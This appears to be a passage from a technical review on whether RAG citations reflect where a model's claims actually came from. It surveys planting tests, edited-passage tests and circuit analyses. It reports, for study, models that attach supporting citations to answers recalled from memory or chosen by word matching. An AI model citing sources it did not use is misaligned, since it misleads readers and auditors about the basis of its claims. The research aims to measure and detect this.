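### Textual traces of copying

The two-model argument assumes that the recalling model could have written the same claim as the copying model. Some claims are so unlikely to come from memory that this assumption fails, and a reader can then tell the claim's origin from the passage and the claim alone.

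The clearest case is a copied error. Suppose the passage misprints the Eiffel Tower's opening year, 1889, as 1898, and the model writes 1898. Suppose also, with invented numbers again, that a model relying on the passage would write the wrong year 95% of the time and a model relying on memory would write it 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 95, which raises the probability that the model used the passage from 50% to about 99%. A support scorer passes this claim just as it would a correct one, so someone has to compare the claim with the truth to notice the evidence. If the error is rare, a false claim that passes can be much better evidence that the model used its source than a true claim that passes. But if many websites repeat the same wrong year, the model may have learned it in training.

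Some researchers plant such traces deliberately. *ContextLeak* (2025) tests whether private examples in a model's prompt leak into its output. One of its markers is a false statement, such as that the sun rises in the west, which is easy to identify because it contradicts what the model should have learned in training. *Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) describes a way to detect RAG systems that use documents without permission. A language model adds facts to a document, then writes a question that nobody can answer without both the document and the added facts. If the added facts appear nowhere else, a correct answer is strong evidence that the system used the document.

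A missing trace is much weaker evidence. *SentinelRAG* (2026) also protects document collections with invented knowledge, and its tests include prompts designed to defeat this protection. One prompt tells the model to refuse if the answer depends on an apparently fictitious entity, such as a medication that does not exist. A model that follows this instruction has to process the passage to recognise the invention, but its answer contains nothing from the passage. Ordinary paraphrasing can also remove traces.

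Unusual wording is weaker evidence than an unusual fact that a model used the passage. Models can reproduce some of their training text word for word, so a sentence that matches a Wikipedia passage might have come from the passage or from memory. A model can also take its wording from the passage and the fact from memory. If a passage says that the Eiffel Tower "first received the curious public" in 1889 and the model repeats this phrase, the phrase probably came from the passage, but the model might have recalled the year from memory.

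A model's written reasoning can also contain traces of memory. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues had models follow links from one page to another, and recorded how often a model's reasoning named something that no page it had visited mentioned. One model, for instance, reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium when Belgium had not come up. With real names and only the links visible, this happened in 48% of steps for GPT-5-mini and 60% for Gemini-2.0-Flash. When the models could also read the pages, the figures fell to 35% and 15%. Such details show that memory contributed, but they rarely help to identify the origin of cited claims that pass a support check, because a claim that adds a detail missing from its passage should fail the check.

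### When a model uses a passage and misreads it

A claim that fails the check may still have come from the passage rather than the model's memory. Suppose a passage about the Orlen Bridge, the invented bridge from the scoring example, says that engineers planned to open it in 1928 but it opened in 1931. If a model answers "1928", the passage does not support the claim, but the model almost certainly got the year from the passage.

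*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) found a similar error in a different task, where image-processing models had to transcribe a highlighted word in a document. The experimenters distorted the word in three ways. In 3.8% to 4.0% of cases, the models gave an unrelated word, usually one from elsewhere in the document. In a listing for an audiobook about the keto diet, the highlighted word was "health", but the model answered "keto" under all three distortions. The document had clearly influenced the answer, even though the answer did not match the highlighted word.

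The SeedRG results suggest that misreading may be common on harder questions. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct documents for the HotpotQA questions with new entities, it answered only 43.2% correctly, down from 83.8% on the originals. Most of the wrong answers probably did not come from memory, since the entities were new. Some of the altered questions may be faulty, but this cannot explain all the failures, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 73.0% of the same questions correctly. With the same documents, Claude correctly answered at least 22 of the 74 questions that GPT-5 got wrong. The published scores do not separate GPT-5's misreadings from its refusals.

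If a model misreads its passages often enough, passing a support check can be evidence that a claim was recalled, and failing can be evidence that it was derived. For the famous fact in the first table, 90% of recalled claims have support. If misreading reduced support among derived claims to 70%, the likelihood ratio would be 0.78, and a pass would lower the probability of derivation from 50% to 44%. A failure would raise it from 50% to 75%, because 30% of derived claims would fail, compared with 10% of recalled ones. For the obscure fact, with the same rate of misreading, a failure would still be evidence of recall, and the probability of derivation would be 25%.

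Missing support is better evidence of recall when the answer appears nowhere in the document collection. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses 18 such questions, called "knowledge-gap canaries". The experimenters verified while building the collection that no document in it provides the answer, so the system should decline to answer. They penalise every answer, even a correct one, because a system that answers these questions from memory is likely to invent an answer when it doesn't remember one. A correct answer must come from memory or a lucky guess, but a wrong answer is harder to interpret because the model may have misread a related passage.

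## How an answer from memory acquires a supporting citation

When a model recalls an answer instead of reading it in a passage, the system still has to choose a document to cite. Depending on the design, it may use a separate search, a program that matches claims to passages, or the model itself. None of these methods depends on where the claim came from.

### When the system adds the citation

In a generate-then-retrieve system, one of several designs that Wallat and colleagues distinguish, the model answers without any passages and the system then searches for support, so every supporting citation is post-rationalised. The PaLM system that Bohnet and colleagues tested is an example.

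In a retrieve-then-generate system, the model receives passages before it answers. In some of these systems, the model writes its answer without citations, and the system then runs a second, independent search to find support. The model may well have used a passage from the first search, but the citation does not show this. *SAFE* (2025) uses one category, post-generation attribution, for both answers from internal knowledge and answers from RAG. A reader who knows only that a system adds its citations afterwards therefore cannot tell whether the model had any passages to work from.

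Wallat and colleagues call the citations of both designs unfaithful by design. This is slightly too strong for retrieve-then-generate systems, because a citation can meet their definition of faithfulness by luck if both searches return the same passage and the model took the claim from it.

Other systems have the model write the answer and its citations together. The citation marker usually comes after the claim it is attached to, so when the model writes the marker in "Berlin is Germany's capital [1]", it has already written "Berlin". The model can cite a passage it used to produce the claim, but nothing in the procedure ensures that it will.

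| Design | Passages in the prompt when the model writes the claim | How the system picks the citation | Could the cited passage have influenced the claim? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer, then search | None | A search for support | No |
| Answer from passages, cite later | Yes | Another search for support | Only if it was also in the prompt |
| Answer and cite together | Yes | The model writes a marker | Yes, but nothing guarantees it |

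Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG, splits the last design into four steps. It predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which ones it will cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with citations. Wallat and colleagues compared its predictions with its citations on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The model cited every document it had selected in 820 answers and only some of them in 522. In 12 answers it cited a document it had not selected, and in 76 it cited nothing. Wallat and colleagues take this mismatch as a reason to question the citations, but it is weak evidence because a model can reasonably leave out a document that turns out to be unnecessary.

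### Choosing a passage because it agrees

Suppose that the citation step compares the claim with every available passage and cites the best match. As before, write φ(*p*, *c*) = 1 if passage *p* supports claim *c*, and 0 if it does not. If *A* is the set of available passages and the step always finds a supporting passage when there is one, the cited passage *p*\* satisfies

φ(*p*\*, *c*) = max φ(*p*, *c*) over all *p* in *A*.

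A citation added to an answer from memory passes a support check whenever at least one passage in the collection supports the claim. The score therefore measures whether the collection contains support.

This selection also makes a pass much weaker evidence of where the claim came from. As an invented example, suppose that each of five retrieved passages independently has a 40% chance of supporting a recalled claim. A citation picked at random would pass 40% of the time. Citing the best of the five would pass 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵), because only one of them has to support the claim. If claims derived from the passages pass 95% of the time in either case, the likelihood ratio for derived over recalled claims falls from 2.4 to 1.03, so a pass is almost no evidence that the claim was derived.

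Some developers use this kind of selection to repair citations. *CiteFix* (2025), for example, corrects them after the model has written its answer. Suppose a model writes an answer with ten cited claims, taking six from its passages and recalling four. Seven of the citations pass a support check. If a repair tool replaces the other three with better matches, all ten pass. This helps a reader who wants to verify the claims, but the model still recalled four of them.

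The provenance does change if a tool rewrites the claim itself. If the model recalled 1930 and the tool changes it to 1931 to match the passage, the new year comes from the passage. A repair tool could also use information from inside the model. An appendix to *CiteFix* describes a toy experiment on whether attention scores can identify the document a particular fact came from. These scores measure how strongly the model draws on each part of its prompt.

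Developers who choose a design by its citation scores may pick the one that reveals least about where its answers came from. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that cite while writing with methods that add or check citations afterwards. It scored the citations against reference lists. Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response, and correctness combines precision and recall. The first two rows of the table compare the most advanced method of each kind.

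| Dataset | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE | 37% | 75% | 21% | 42% |
| LongBench-Cite | 65% | 78% | 12% | 12% |
| FEVER | 27% | 74% | 94% | 75% |

Two human annotators also judged whether the cited evidence supported every claim in a response. It did in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of the others. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses. This is reasonable advice if the aim is to give readers sources they can check, but none of these scores measures whether the model used the sources. In FEVER, for example, the claims come with the dataset, so the methods that cite afterwards attach a source to a sentence the model did not write.

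### What happens inside the model when it cites

If the model writes its own citations, researchers can study which of its components produce them. Van Dort and Heuss did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The model processes text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the information at each position.

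Van Dort and Heuss asked the model each question twice. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", one prompt contained the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the other contained an unrelated fact with a similar sentence structure. In both prompts, they told the model to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They took their measurement right after the answer, where the model could write either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

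They then used activation patching, which copies the internal values of one component from one run into the other. If *D* is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop, the score of a component is

(*D* after patching − *D* with the unrelated document) / (*D* with the relevant document − *D* with the unrelated document).

Suppose that *D* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one, and that copying a component from the relevant run into the unrelated run raises *D* from −2 to 1. The score is then 3/6, so this component restores half of the difference.

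No single component controlled whether the model cited. Corrupting one attention head in the sixteenth layer removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but copying in a single intact head typically restored only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must all hold before the model cites.

One of these conditions seems to be that the document and the question share a name. A feed-forward network at the start of the model processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result passes to the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, yet changing the internal values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation. The model seems to mark the name as one that also appears in the document, and later layers use this mark in determining whether the model cites it.

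Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on its citation. We would expect it to be if the model cited a document because it had just taken the answer from it. They suggest that a separate process, based on shallow cues, can produce the citation while another produces the answer.

Their attempts to steer the model partly support this. When they amplified citation-promoting components by 20%, the model added more than 90% of the citations it had missed, and its answers stayed about as accurate. Weakening a set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On HotpotQA, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the required documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. It also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, so citing and answering are probably not entirely separate.

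The experiment can't fully separate "cite if the name matches" from "cite if the document has the answer", because in these pairs the document that names the right country also answers the question, while the unrelated document does neither. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would test which rule the model follows. Van Dort and Heuss also acknowledge that they studied one model with one document at a time and did not trace how it produced its answers. Their results suggest that the model can cite a document without using it, but do not show how often this happens.

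*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied citations in long reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. It measured how strongly the feed-forward networks changed the model's internal state at the citation number. Researchers associate these networks with recalling stored facts, and attention with reading the prompt. In both models, the feed-forward networks contributed more when the citation supported its sentence than when it did not.

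This fits the idea that a model cites well when the passage agrees with what it already knows. Dassen and colleagues prefer the explanation that memory corroborates the passage rather than replacing it. Their measurements are compatible with both explanations, because they measured at the citation number rather than at the words of the claim, and because feed-forward networks do more than recall facts. Familiar facts may also be easier both to recall and to cite correctly, which would be enough to explain the association.

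Dassen and colleagues combined this measurement with three others to detect bad citations. The best detector reached an AUROC of 0.737, meaning it ranked a random bad citation above a random good one 73.7% of the time. But the labels came from a language-model judge that checked only whether the cited document supported the sentence, so the detector learned to predict support even though it uses signals from inside the generating model.

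### Planting a model's own words in other documents

Wallat and colleagues tested for shallow matching without looking inside the model. They had Command R+ answer a question with citations, appended a short cited phrase from the answer to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. In one case, the model first answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, citing documents 1 and 2. After Wallat and colleagues added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a text about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon text as well as documents 1 and 2.

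The researchers planted phrases in three kinds of document. In about a third of the tests, the original phrase did not reappear in the new answer. They discarded these tests because they could not compare the citations for the same statement.

| Document with the planted phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the answer | Model cited the planted document | Share of the answers with the phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
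| Random, from another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The model followed the planted phrase far more often when the document was already relevant to the question. The random documents also contained a matching phrase, so surface matching is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

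Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the planted documents contained enough information to answer the question. When the model had cited a planted document, they gave it that document alone. It produced the original phrase again in 14% to 21% of cases, so most of the planted documents probably did not contain the claim. When they gave it all the documents it had originally cited for the phrase, it produced the phrase again in 30% to 41% of cases.

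If the model had recalled most of the answers from memory, it should often have repeated them when the prompt contained only the planted document. The low figure suggests that many of the answers depended on the other documents, although a model trained for RAG may also omit an answer it could recall if the documents do not contain it. Recovery was also low with the original documents, which shows that the wording of the answers was unstable.

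### Adding a control without planted words

A model might cite the altered document even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore repeated the experiment with a control and subtracted the citation rate without planted words from the rate with them. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model, and planted whichever four consecutive words from a cited sentence had the most characters.

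Asked "Who plays Joker in Batman: The Dark Knight?", the model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4 summarised the plot of a Batman cartoon episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, even though passage 1 was still in the prompt.

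The necessary control depends on where the planted words go. If they go into a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite, removing them restores the original prompt. The model always output its most probable next word, so it would repeat its original answer without that citation, and the control rate is zero. Adding a passage from another question changes the prompt even without planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan had to run a control with the passage alone. The models cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

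The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for a different sentence. On one dataset, Khan and Bhuyan selected 61 such passages, so the model had cited all of them before planting. After planting, it cited 50 of them (82%) somewhere in the answer, but that rate doesn't show that planting led to the citations. Khan and Bhuyan therefore count only citations attached to the sentence that matches the original claim.

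The table shows the effect of planting under this stricter count, in percentage points after subtracting the control. The passages in the first three datasets come from Wikipedia, and those in RAGTruth come from the web.

| Dataset | Retrieved passage, not cited before | Passage from another question | Passage cited for another sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 10.8 | 13.0 |
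| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 19.7 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 10.6 |

The last column is reliable only for RAGTruth, because the other datasets had few suitable questions. Khan and Bhuyan cannot explain why the first column is so much lower on RAGTruth, which also has longer answers. They sensibly warn against treating the rate from one dataset as a property of the model.

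These figures are far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two experiments differ in more than the model. Command R+ can cite several documents for one phrase, so it can add the planted document and keep the others, as it did with the Nixon text. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the planted passage had to replace the original one. They also counted every test, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the answer. If the tests discarded for Command R+ are counted as cases where it did not follow the phrase, its 57% falls to 39%. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the same statement, so the misleading 82% does not discredit their results. However, without a control run, it is unclear how many of the new citations would have appeared anyway.

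### What a moved citation shows

Planting tests how a model picks a citation. In the simplest case, the model picks one by matching words or by checking which passage supports the claim, and it may have got the answer from a passage or from memory.

| Where the answer came from | How the model picks the citation | After planting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A passage | Matching words | Citation can move |
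| Memory | Matching words | Citation can move |
| A passage | Checking for support | Citation stays |
| Memory | Checking for support | Citation stays |

When a citation moves to a passage containing planted words, that is evidence that the model chose the citation by matching words, but it does not show that the model recalled the answer from memory. The Qwen model could have gotten Heath Ledger's name from passage 1 and still have cited passage 4 because of the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan write that the model already had the answer in memory, but the test does not establish this.

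A citation that does not move doesn't show that the model used the passage, because a model can recall an answer and then carefully choose a passage that supports it. On Natural Questions, 86% of the citations did not move, but some of these may still have been unfaithful.

A model that moves its citation may also be following instructions. Khan and Bhuyan instruct the model to answer using only the numbered passages, and after the planting, passage 4 does contain some of the answer's words. They acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so the words' position could explain part of the effect.

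Khan and Bhuyan argue that a reader who opens passage 4 will find the wording of the claim and be reassured. This might be true of a hurried reader, but an accurate entailment check should reject the passage, because the planted fragment breaks off before it names a role and the rest of the passage concerns a cartoon. Planting therefore mostly creates citations that a support check can catch. Without planting, a passage that shares a claim's wording is more likely to support it, and when it does, a citation chosen by the same shallow method will pass the check.

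### Why 57% is not a base rate

Wallat and colleagues write in their abstract that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. In their conclusion, they more carefully describe 57% as the share of insertions that led to post-rationalisation. The figure is the highest of three results and comes from 476 answers to prompts that the experimenters had altered. It does not measure how often Command R+ produces unfaithful citations in response to unaltered prompts.

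The two rates can differ by any amount. A model that takes every claim from its passages but chooses citations by matching words could follow the planted phrase in 57% of tests without recalling any answers from memory. A model that recalls every answer might never follow a planted phrase if it always checks that the passages it cites support its claims. Estimating a base rate requires a sample of ordinary citations and a test of whether each cited passage influenced its claim. The edited-passage tests of Abbas and colleagues, covered in the next section, come closer to meeting these requirements.

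Khan and Bhuyan make the same unsupported inference from their own figures. They found that about one citation in seven moved after planting on Natural Questions and HAGRID, and about one in eleven on QAMPARI. But they write in their abstract that "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful" on Wikipedia-based questions.

### Agents trained to give correct answers

A model trained to find correct answers by searching may not learn to cite the passages it uses. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. During training, a program compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer and rewards the agent if they match. R-Search also earns rewards for steps in its search, but no agent's reward depends on its citations.

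All four models received the same five passages for each question. The table shows how often, in percent, each model followed words planted in a retrieved passage it had not cited for the sentence.

| Dataset | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
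| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

None of the agents showed a detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate was 3.0 percentage points higher than the original model's (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

Khan and Bhuyan estimate that they would probably have detected a difference of about seven points. A fall that large would halve the original model's rate on Natural Questions, and the rate on RAGTruth is too low to fall that far. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2, so a substantial improvement remains possible.

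The agents' developers had trained them to run their own searches over several turns, but here they had to answer from passages they had not chosen. The results may not hold for agents that do their own searching. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the original model, and the test could not include the questions it declined. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because it included no model trained on the same data by another method.

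Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training and penalizing the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This might teach a model to stop matching words. But a model could also avoid the penalty by checking more carefully which passage supports its answer, while still recalling the answer from memory.

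## Supported answers that were recalled from memory

Planting words in a passage tests how a model picks a citation. Abbas and colleagues test where the answer came from by changing a fact in the passages and asking the question again. If the model took the fact from the passages, its answer should change too. The share of claims they find were recalled from memory depends heavily on how they edit the passages.

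### The edited-passage test

The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages. A program looks for a number, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages.
2. The program replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
4. The program checks which of the two numbers is in the new answer.

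The claim counts as derived from the passages if the new answer contains the false number, and as recalled if it contains the original number. Abbas and colleagues discard the case if the answer contains neither. They also exclude questions that contain the original number, because the model could read it there.

These examples come from Qwen2.5-7B:

| Question | Year in the edited passages | Year in the new answer | Label |
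| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When was the first Apple iPhone made? | 1967 | 1967 | Derived |
| When did the Seljuk Empire begin and end? | 1866 | 1037 | Recalled |
| Who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*? | 1952 | 1977 | Recalled |

The iPhone did not exist in 1967, so an answer that gives that year shows that the model took it from its passages. In the last row, the label applies only to the edited number. The question asks for an actor, and the model mentioned the film's year in passing. It may have recalled the year from memory but taken the actor's name, Jerry Reed, from a passage.

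As in Khan and Bhuyan's planting test, the model would repeat its first answer if the passages stayed the same, so any change in the answer must come from the edit to the passages.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) introduced this kind of edit, known as entity substitution, and a score called the memorization ratio. The ratio is the number of answers that keep the original fact, divided by the number that give either the original or the substitute. Abbas and colleagues calculate their rate in the same way. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number in 35 cases and gave the false one in 391, so its rate is 35 / (35 + 391) = 8.2%.

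### How often the models kept the original number

Abbas and colleagues tested six open models on 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers. Each prompt contained five retrieved passages and two worked examples.

| Model | Recalled / decided claims | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 / 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 / 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
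| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 / 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 / 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 / 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 / 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

Every model followed the edited passages in at least 84% of decided claims. Missing knowledge does not fully explain this, because Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of its claims and still switched to the false number in 191 of them.

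Within the Qwen family, the rate mostly rises with size, though the 3B and 7B models barely differ. This may be partly because the smallest model has memorized too little to answer from memory instead of from the passages. Llama-3.1-8B has nearly twice the rate of Qwen2.5-7B, a model of about the same size, so size does not fully explain the differences.

Abbas and colleagues describe these rates as shares of "citable claims", but the test covers only claims with a suitable number. About 70% of ASQA answers had one, compared with 16.5% on ELI5, which asks for long explanations, and 21.8% on QAMPARI, which asks for lists. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 4 of 89 decided claims on ELI5 and 3 of 124 on QAMPARI, too few for a useful comparison. On ASQA, between 19% and 24% of the tests were undecided, and nobody knows whether those claims resemble the others.

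### How the edit changes the rate

The rates in the table come from edits that moved a year by 18 to 40 years. Abbas and colleagues also tried smaller and larger changes on two models.

| Change to the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

On the smaller model, the largest edits gave more than three times the rate of the smallest. A model is right to reject an impossible date, and it might have used the same passage if the date had been plausible. The smallest edits are therefore the fairest test, and their rates of 4.6% and 8.5% are better estimates for these two models than the headline figures.

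The Seljuk example is a particularly poor test of provenance. Its edit moved the founding of the empire by 829 years, because the program treated only numbers from 1600 to 2029 as years and multiplied all others by a factor. The program also misidentified some numbers, such as matching "1982" inside "1982-83". These errors affected only 25 decided claims for Qwen2.5-7B, and excluding them lowers its rate from 8.2% to 8.0%.

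A more serious error affected an earlier version of the experiment, which edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage could be titled "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text gave the year as 2029. If the model answered 2016, the program classified the claim as recalled, although the model could have read the year in the title. Abbas and colleagues discovered this when human annotators disagreed with the program's labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. They then edited the titles as well and excluded questions that contained the number.

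| Model | Dataset | Rate with titles unedited | Rate after the correction | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ASQA | 22.3% | 15.7% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ASQA | 12.4% | 6.5% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ASQA | 18.7% | 8.2% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ELI5 | 14.7% | 4.5% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | QAMPARI | 16.2% | 2.4% | 85% |

Abbas and colleagues say that the error roughly doubled the rates. This is about right for the two Qwen models on ASQA, but correcting the error lowered Llama's rate by only 30% and lowered the QAMPARI rate by 85%. Before the correction, the rates were similar across datasets, which made the finding look stable.

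Other clues may have survived even the corrected edit. For example, if a passage gives a person's birth year and their age at an event, the model can work out the event's original year. For 6 of its 35 recalled claims, Qwen2.5-7B could not produce the number without the passages. In those cases, the passages may have helped it recall the number, or the model may have worked it out from the remaining clues.

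Qwen2.5-7B also recalled a larger share of decided claims when the prompt included worked examples, 12.6% with four examples compared with 5.4% with none. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the examples encourage the model to cite and so give it more citable claims to get wrong. That could explain a larger number of recalled claims, but not a larger share. The number of retrieved passages made no detectable difference, with rates between 7.7% and 9.3% for one to ten passages.

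### Answers that report both numbers

The largest Qwen model often flagged the edit. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the edited date, December 20, 2029, and added that the dates in the passages seemed unusually high. Abbas and colleagues found that 140 of this model's answers, about a quarter of its tests, contained both numbers and an objection to the source. The other five models produced six such answers in total.

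The 14B model still objected in 43 cases when the edits moved years by only two to five, so the objections were not confined to impossible dates.

In these answers, the model has evidently used both the passage and its memory, so neither "derived" nor "recalled" describes them well. Abbas and colleagues count them as derived because the answer gives the false number. This choice has a large effect on the 14B model's rate:

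| Treatment of the 140 answers | Recalled / decided claims | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as derived | 56 / 420 | 13.3% |
| Leave out | 56 / 280 | 20.0% |
| Count as recalled | 196 / 420 | 46.7% |

The last row is an extreme, but human readers show some of the same tendency. After correcting the titles, Abbas and colleagues had three graduate students judge 120 cases from the 14B model without seeing the program's labels. The students' majority judgment matched the program's in 82.8% of the cases that received a label, slightly more often than any two students agreed with each other. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the program had called a claim derived and the students called it recalled. Fifteen of those answers followed the passage while objecting to it.

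The agreement is good enough to take the labels seriously, but it was measured only on the model that produces the most objections. The labels may be more or less reliable for the other models.

### Recalled claims carry citations too

A reader might hope that a model would leave out the citation when it answers from memory. The four larger models rarely did.

| Model | Recalled claims with a citation | Derived claims with a citation |
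| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 of 38 (95%) | 392 of 417 (94%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 35 (100%) | 373 of 390 (96%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50 of 56 (89%) | 209 of 224 (93%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 of 70 (94%) | 362 of 371 (98%) |

The derived column excludes answers that objected to the source. The two smallest models often left out citations for both kinds of claim, probably because they were worse at following the format.

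For the larger models, then, readers can tell almost nothing from a citation about whether a claim came from memory. In this experiment, a careful reader could still catch the recalled claims because the edited passages give a different number. The model's answer about *Smokey and the Bandit* dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages, but no passage still contained that year. With the original passages, the same citations could have looked sound.

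### Why the entailment scores were near chance

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an entailment check could identify the recalled claims. They used an NLI model to score each claim from the edited run against each edited passage, and kept the claim's highest entailment score. If recalled claims had less support, low scores would indicate recall and the AUROC would be above 0.5.

The AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.55 for all six generating models, and every confidence interval included 0.5. Three other NLI models did little better. Across all 24 combinations of checker and generating model, the average AUROC was 0.532. The highest, 0.650, came from the smallest Qwen model, which had only six recalled claims. Checking only the cited passage didn't help either, with an AUROC of 0.532 for Qwen2.5-7B.

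Abbas and colleagues conclude that support checks inherently cannot detect recall, because a model that answers from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. This is true for ordinary passages, as the example of the two models and the Eiffel Tower showed. But it can't explain these scores, because the edit had removed the recalled number from every passage, leaving the model no agreeing passage to cite. None of the 35 recalled claims from Qwen2.5-7B cited a passage that contained the claimed number.

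An accurate checker should therefore have rejected the recalled claims. The table shows what it would do in each situation, using the film and the iPhone as examples.

| Passages | Recalled claim | Derived claim | AUROC of an accurate checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Claim 1977, passage 1977: pass | Claim 2007, passage 2007: pass | 0.5 |
| Edited | Claim 1977, passage 1952: fail | Claim 1967, passage 1967: pass | Close to 1.0 |

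A simple text search would have done well on the edited passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, 96.5% of the derived claims with citations cited a passage that contained the claimed number, compared with none of the recalled claims. Searching the cited passage for that number alone would have given an AUROC of about 0.98. This comparison favors the text search because the labels depend on matching numbers, but it shows how much information was available to the NLI models.

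The NLI model also gave the derived claims low entailment scores, averaging 0.214 compared with 0.329 for recalled claims. An average of 0.214 means that at least 57% of the derived claims scored below 0.5, the usual threshold for a pass. Some of these low scores may be correct, because a sentence can contain the right number and also a detail that the passage lacks, but this probably does not explain most of them. More likely, these checkers are poor at comparing a long answer sentence with a whole passage, and respond more to a shared topic than to a changed year.

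The near-chance scores show that these four NLI models were weak checkers on this task, but not whether a good checker could detect recall in ordinary use. Testing that would require scoring the original claims against the original passages and using the edited run only to label each claim as recalled or derived. Abbas and colleagues report no such scores. If the two-model argument is right, an accurate checker would pass nearly all the claims in both groups, so its AUROC would be close to 0.5.

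A better checker, such as a large prompted model, might well score close to 1.0 on the edited passages. This would not contradict the argument, because the edit would have made answers recalled from memory differ from answers taken from the passage.

### Using an entailment check to read the result of an edit

An entailment check can still be useful in an edited-passage test. Suppose a passage says that the Orlen Bridge, the invented bridge from earlier, opened in 1931. An auditor changes the year to 1938, asks the model again, and checks the new claim against both versions of the passage.

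| New claim | Supported by the edited passage? | Supported by the original passage? | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It opened in 1938 | Yes | No | The model followed the edit |
| It opened in 1931 | No | Yes | The model kept the original fact |
| It opened in the 1930s | Yes | Yes | The edit did not test this claim |
| It opened in 1928 | No | No | Undecided |

This procedure could extend the test beyond numbers. An auditor could change a cause, a legal condition or a side effect, and the check would detect the new version even if it was reworded. Text search can't do this reliably, which is one reason the test covered so few ELI5 answers.

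The auditor gets the causal evidence by changing the passage and rerunning the model, and uses the entailment check only to interpret the outcome. The check also has to be accurate. An auditor using the NLI models that Abbas and colleagues tested would often misread the result.

### Models mostly follow a contradicting passage

Recent commercial models follow a contradicting text even more readily than the open models above. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

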